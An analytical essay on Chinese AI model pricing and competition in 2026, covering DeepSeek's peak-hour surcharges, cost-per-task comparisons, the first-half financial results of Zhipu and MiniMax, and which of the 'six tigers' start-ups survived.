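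DeepSeek moved from discounts to price increases within a few months. In May 2026 it made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent, and ByteDance and Tencent had to follow, according to *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). At the end of June it announced that it would double its prices during Beijing's working hours. On 1 August, Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) presented the latest V4-Flash as a sign that AI was becoming a cheap commodity. Less than two weeks later, DeepSeek announced that V4-Flash would cost $1.32 per million output tokens at peak times, nearly five times as much as before, and half that at other times. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", as quoted in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026).

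American companies, by contrast, were cutting prices or cancelling increases. OpenAI cut the output price of its light model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $6 to $1.20, which made it slightly cheaper than V4-Flash at peak times. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half the price of its predecessor, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% increase for Claude Sonnet 5. 龚 (2026) says in *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* that most commentators credited competition from cheap Chinese models, though OpenAI cited greater efficiency.

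One way to measure Zhang's cost per unit of intelligence is to compare what models of similar ability cost for the same task. 凤凰网's *国产模型涨价，美国模型降价，token价值规律* (2026) compares models on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | 60.4% | $1.59 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna, original version | 59.5% | $0.67 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna, July update | 59.6% | $0.18 |
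| DeepSeek V4-Flash, July update | Similar to Luna | $0.042 |

The scores are nearly equal, but Kimi K3 cost about 38 times as much per task as V4-Flash. The four models rank in the same order by output price per token as by cost per task, so the listed prices were a fair guide to which was cheaper on this test.

The DeepSeek figure predates the August increase. If the whole cost per task rose in line with the output price, it would be about 20 cents at peak times and 10 cents at other times. DeepSeek would then have lost its advantage over Luna during the working day and kept it at night.

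When a customer sends the same long document again, DeepSeek can reuse the results in its cache and charge much less than the listed price for new input. After the August increase, V4-Pro, its stronger model, cost 9 yuan per million new input tokens at peak times but 0.3 yuan for input already in the cache, according to 江瀚视野 (2026), in *GPT开始免费，DS却涨价了，大模型价格战为何逆转？*. A customer with a billion input tokens a month would pay 9,000 yuan if all of them were new. If 90% were in the cache, the bill would be 1,170 yuan, close to what DeepSeek-V2 would have cost in 2024. 龚 reports a cache rate above 90% for Kimi K3, so 90% is plausible for customers who repeatedly send much the same material.

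The discount for cached input supports Zhang's choice of measure, as does the fact that in early August 2026 DeepSeek was selling a far better model for roughly what it charged in 2024. By November 2026 a TMTPost article, *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始*, had taken a similar view, declaring the price war over and a "cost war" under way, in which developers use better engineering to lower what customers actually spend.

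Her judgement does not fully explain competition in 2026, however. Moonshot had priced Kimi K3 at more than three times its previous model, and on one puzzle test K3 cost almost nine times as much per task as the updated Luna for nearly the same score. K3 may have been better value for coding or office work, which a puzzle test measures poorly. Some customers were also not very sensitive to price. According to leaked internal notes that 凤凰网 describes, Liang Wenfeng believed that doubling DeepSeek's prices would barely reduce use and that cutting them further would barely increase it.

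Computing power was also scarce. The rent for an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, 钟 reports, and DeepSeek ran short of capacity in early August. A company short of capacity has little reason to cut prices to attract more customers, however cheaply its model can complete a task. MiniMax was still advertising its low price in late August, at 2.1 yuan per million input tokens and 8.4 yuan per million output tokens, according to 第一财经's *部分国产大模型调用量暴涨6800% 部分大模型词元价格降至国外十分之一* (2026). Its input price was more than four times what Alibaba had charged for Qwen-Long after its cut in May 2024.

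## Which companies were expected to last, and which did

Neither Zhang nor Jazzyear is known to have ranked the model companies they expected to survive. Jazzyear publishes company lists every year, but it bases them on what companies have already done. On its NetEase account, it describes the 2026 Jiazi 100 as a record of the past year's representative innovators. The forecasts that name survivors come from other people, mostly executives and investors with a stake in the result.

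### Zhang's conditions for survival

In her 2025 report, Zhang expected independent consumer apps to struggle. This fits her idea of Default AI, since built-in AI gives people less reason to install a separate app. In her August 2026 talk, she named early entry and a steady supply of milestones for investors as further conditions for a company to last.

The condition about apps is the easiest to check. At the end of 2024, Zhipu's consumer app had 25 million users and brought in just over 10 million yuan a year, according to Liu, or less than half a yuan per user. MiniMax's consumer products did much better, earning $42.6 million in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, as Bu reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. But their share of the company's revenue fell from 69.7% to 36.6%, because sales to developers and businesses grew eightfold. Zhang was too pessimistic about MiniMax's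 apps, but the company would be much weaker if it had relied on them.

### Whom others expected to last

A company can survive without making leading models, and by late 2024 some of the six tigers seemed to be choosing that route. According to KrASIA's *Two of China's AI tigers abandon pre-trained models to pursue app-driven growth*, the technology site 36Kr reported that two of them, which it did not name, had cut back their pre-training teams and turned to applications. Similar speculation circulated about Baidu that September, but the company denied it.

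DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the start-ups look even weaker. Osawa wrote in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles* that the six faced a real test of survival, but added that DeepSeek had not shown how China's AI industry could make money. Wu Shichun, founding partner of the investment firm Plum Ventures, said he had once thought the six were paving the way for the big technology companies, but now even the big companies looked to him like stepping stones for DeepSeek.

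The clearest forecast came from Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI in March 2025. He predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance might eventually dominate the Chinese market (Zhang Xinyue, 2025). The headline of that report, *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China*, goes further than Lee did, because smaller companies can survive in a market that others dominate. Lee left his own company off the list, which makes the forecast more credible, but Alibaba was an investor in 01.AI, so he was not a neutral judge of Alibaba's prospects.

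### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now publish accounts. The table combines figures from Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) and Bu's article on MiniMax. Figures in brackets are from a year earlier.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (191 million), now about $140 million | $117 million ($30 million) |
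| Share from APIs and related services | 86.5% (about 15%) | 63.4% (30.3%) |
| Gross margin | 26.4% (50%) | 17.9% (12.1%) |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan | $297 million |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan (2.36 billion) | $358 million ($402 million) |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan (1.75 billion) | $293 million (about $139 million) |

Caixin gives matching revenue figures in *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) for Zhipu and *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) for MiniMax.

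Net losses fell at both Zhipu and MiniMax, as Yicai Global reports in *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (Z.AI is Zhipu's newer English name) and *MiniMax's Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss*. But net loss includes items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of financial instruments, which have little to do with the cost of running the business. Without these items, Zhipu's loss grew by 12% and MiniMax's more than doubled.

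Zhipu's business has shifted toward selling API access. In the first half of 2025, it earned 84.8% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. That business then shrank by a fifth, while API revenue grew more than 27-fold. Installations had been more profitable, so the shift cut Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, by almost half. The API margin itself rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%, presumably helped by the price increases early in the year.

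Both companies reported much higher sales in August. Zhipu multiplied its API platform's August revenue by 12 to get an annualised figure of $1.6 billion. August alone therefore brought in about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as the first half of the year. MiniMax's annualised figure was $800 million.

Judging by these figures, Zhipu looks considerably closer than MiniMax to covering its costs. Six months at August's pace would give Zhipu about 5.4 billion yuan in revenue and, at a 24.6% margin, 1.3 billion in gross profit, a little over 60% of what it spent on research and development in the first half. If MiniMax calculated its annualised revenue in the same way, six months would bring in $400 million and about $72 million in gross profit, roughly a quarter of its research spending. These rough estimates exclude marketing and administration, and research budgets are rising.

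Investors have valued Zhipu on expectations that go far beyond its present sales. It listed at HK$116.20 a share. On 22 June the price reached HK$2,980, and the company was worth HK$1.07 trillion at the close, according to TMTPost's *智谱回A前夜*. By 31 August the shares had fallen to HK$1,195, 60% below the peak but still more than ten times the listing price.

Politics contributed to the rise. On 13 June, Anthropic withdrew its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a US export-control order, less than 72 hours after releasing them. Zhipu made its GLM-5.2 model fully available the same day and said that no small group should be able to take frontier AI away. Its shares rose 66% the following week. Analysts at Orient Securities and elsewhere argued that customers might now pay more for models they could control. They may be right, but a rival's withdrawal is an unreliable basis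 for a valuation.

In June Zhipu was also planning a second listing, in mainland China, to raise 15 billion yuan, including 12 billion for general-purpose foundation models. Its operating loss in the first half was 2.15 billion yuan, so the full sum would cover about three and a half years of losses at that rate. JPMorgan had predicted that Zhipu would become profitable in 2029. The money would last until then if losses stopped growing, but they were still growing.

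Zhipu almost certainly still trains its own models. The company said in August that it had never stopped developing its base models, according to Now Finance's *智譜半年虧損輕微收窄至20億人民幣*. Its GLM-5.3-Flash used a new architecture and about 30 trillion tokens of pre-training data, and a larger successor was in training. A later model, GLM-5.4, changed the design again. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, quotes Zhipu's explanation that the model runs a group of its layers several times, whereas a standard model runs each layer once. The repeated layers share the same weights, so the model can do more computation on a request without storing more parameters. A company that only adapted other developers' models would have much less scope to make such changes.

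The accounts are less direct evidence about MiniMax's models, but the company spent more than 2.5 times its revenue on research, which would be hard to explain if it had stopped training them.

### Moonshot

Of the start-ups, Moonshot has the strongest claim to have reached the technical frontier. In July 2026 its Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (writing the part of a website or program that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that Moonshot had "all but erased" the American lead. One kind of coding is a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion, but in March 2025 few people were predicting that any of the tigers would lead even in that.

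Moonshot took a different route from Zhipu. At the end of 2024 it was best known for a consumer chatbot with 36 million monthly users, and its founder, Yang Zhilin, was keeping the team small so that each researcher had more chips. Zhipu had nearly 1,000 employees. Moonshot's example suggests that a popular app could help a start-up survive long enough to build a better model, even if the app was not much of a business. A high test score does not show how much money Moonshot makes.

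### StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI

The evidence on the other three tigers is too old to establish what each was building in December 2026, but it shows that they took different paths.

StepFun kept training models. On 25 July 2025, around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it released the weights of Step-3, a reasoning model that handles images as well as text. Alibaba updated its Qwen 3 model the same day, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 three days later, as KrASIA's *China's AI tigers return to the ring* describes. StepFun released another open model, Step 3.5 Flash, in February 2026. It also had a possible way to reach customers without winning users for a separate app. By the end of 2024 it was working with the phone makers OPPO and Honor, whose devices could carry its models, an approach close to what Zhang later called Default AI.

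Baichuan concentrated on medicine. At the end of 2024 it had about 400 employees, planned to double that number within a year and projected orders worth 1 billion to 2 billion yuan. In August 2025 it released Baichuan-M2, a medical model built on Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-32B. Baichuan still had to do substantial training of its own, but Alibaba had paid for the pre-training. Using Qwen was reasonable for a company whose customers want a reliable medical assistant and do not particularly care who pre-trained it. But it meant Baichuan's best-known product of 2025 was not evidence that the company could still build a leading foundation model.

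01.AI withdrew more openly. In January 2025 Lee said it would stop training the very largest models, and the company set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud arm. It then concentrated on AI systems for businesses, including some built on DeepSeek's models. Lee was therefore partly describing a decision he had already made when he gave his forecast two months later.

### DeepSeek and the incumbents

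DeepSeek made pre-training harder to justify for every start-up still doing it. It said it had trained DeepSeek-V3 on just 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and it gave the weights away. A start-up with a weaker model could no longer expect customers to pay much for it. The free weights probably also made it easier for 01.AI to leave the race, although 36Kr's report shows that two of the tigers had begun to retreat before DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024.

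The stronger start-ups suffered less than Wu's remark implied. DeepSeek had shown that a small team with limited chips could compete with American developers, and Zhipu, Moonshot and StepFun needed to convince their investors of the same thing. All three released open models in July 2025. A year later, DeepSeek was still the standard of comparison. A practitioner told TMTPost that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had attracted less attention than DeepSeek, but that many more people were now testing it against the best American models without Zhipu asking them to. In late August 2026, Zhipu's shares rose by more than 10% when it launched a light model to rival DeepSeek's.

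Few people doubted that the incumbents would survive as companies, since they had other businesses to support them. It was less clear whether they would keep building leading models. Alibaba clearly did, and it gained influence over Baichuan, which it had also funded, by supplying the base for Baichuan's medical model. ByteDance and Tencent were still competing on price with DeepSeek in 2026. As the rumour about Baidu shows, even an incumbent's commitment could be doubted, because a company that can afford to train models may still decide to spend the money on applications instead.

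Lee's forecast looks right about the companies he named but too pessimistic about at least three he left out. Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot were still competing in the second half of 2026, and one of them was worth more than a trillion Hong Kong dollars, which he presumably did not expect. He might reply that he was talking about the Chinese market and the long run. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China, so it could do well even if Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek took most of the domestic market. Both listed companies were also making heavy losses, so he could still be right.

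### The October 2026 panel

On 23 October 2026, Zhang chaired a discussion in Beijing on the limits of AI. Her guests were Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and executives from three companies that work on business software, robots and data for robots. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the month before, and its president, Greg Brockman, had welcomed people to the "AGI era". Jazzyear's edited transcript, *对话智谱、银河通用、光轮、滴普* (2026), records how each guest responded.

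Zhang Peng would not call the current period the AGI era, because nobody had defined AGI clearly enough to say when it had arrived. He accepted that AI had met many early definitions, and noted that people no longer talked about the Turing test. But he said neither GPT-6 Astra nor Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the end point, because answering questions and writing some code would not solve most human problems. Zhang Yijia agreed, saying that more capable AI opens up a larger and more complex set of problems, and that the industry had at most finished its "first prologue".

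She then asked whether GPT-6 Astra's success had undermined some existing investments in AI for robots. Sun Dengke, chief financial officer of the robot maker Galbot (银河通用), thought a language model would do the slow reasoning, while a specialised model would control movement and respond to the surroundings. He suggested that a robot might need a language model of only about 1 trillion parameters, even if Zhipu built one of 10 trillion. He said a top chemist may be worse at running a chemical plant than an experienced engineer.

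Zhang Peng only partly agreed with Sun, whose view he described as an argument about getting an acceptable result at the lowest cost. He said that if cost were no object, everyone would want one system with the best mind and the best hands. He expected the two to merge eventually, though perhaps not in his lifetime. Zhang Yijia summed up his position as one all-round AI, given enough computing power and capital. This was not necessarily her own forecast, and in December she also saw a place for small models with specialist knowledge, which is closer to Sun's position.

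The disagreement affects which companies can be expected to survive, and each man's view suits his own company. If Zhang Peng is right, developers of general models will eventually take over much of the work that specialised companies do now. But specialists could have a business for a long time if Sun is right about costs, even if one model could in principle do everything.

Zhao Jiehui, chief executive of the business software company Deepexi (滴普科技), saw a more immediate limit in how little AI had helped his customers. He said that all of his more than 400 large corporate customers believed in its potential, but that it had given their employees more time to slack off without making the companies more efficient. Zhao blamed the private knowledge that companies do not share with model developers. His company sells software to organise that knowledge, so he had reason to stress the problem.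 He is also a Zhipu customer. If buyers like him cannot turn better models into savings for their clients, Zhipu will find it harder to sustain the growth in API sales on which its valuation depends.
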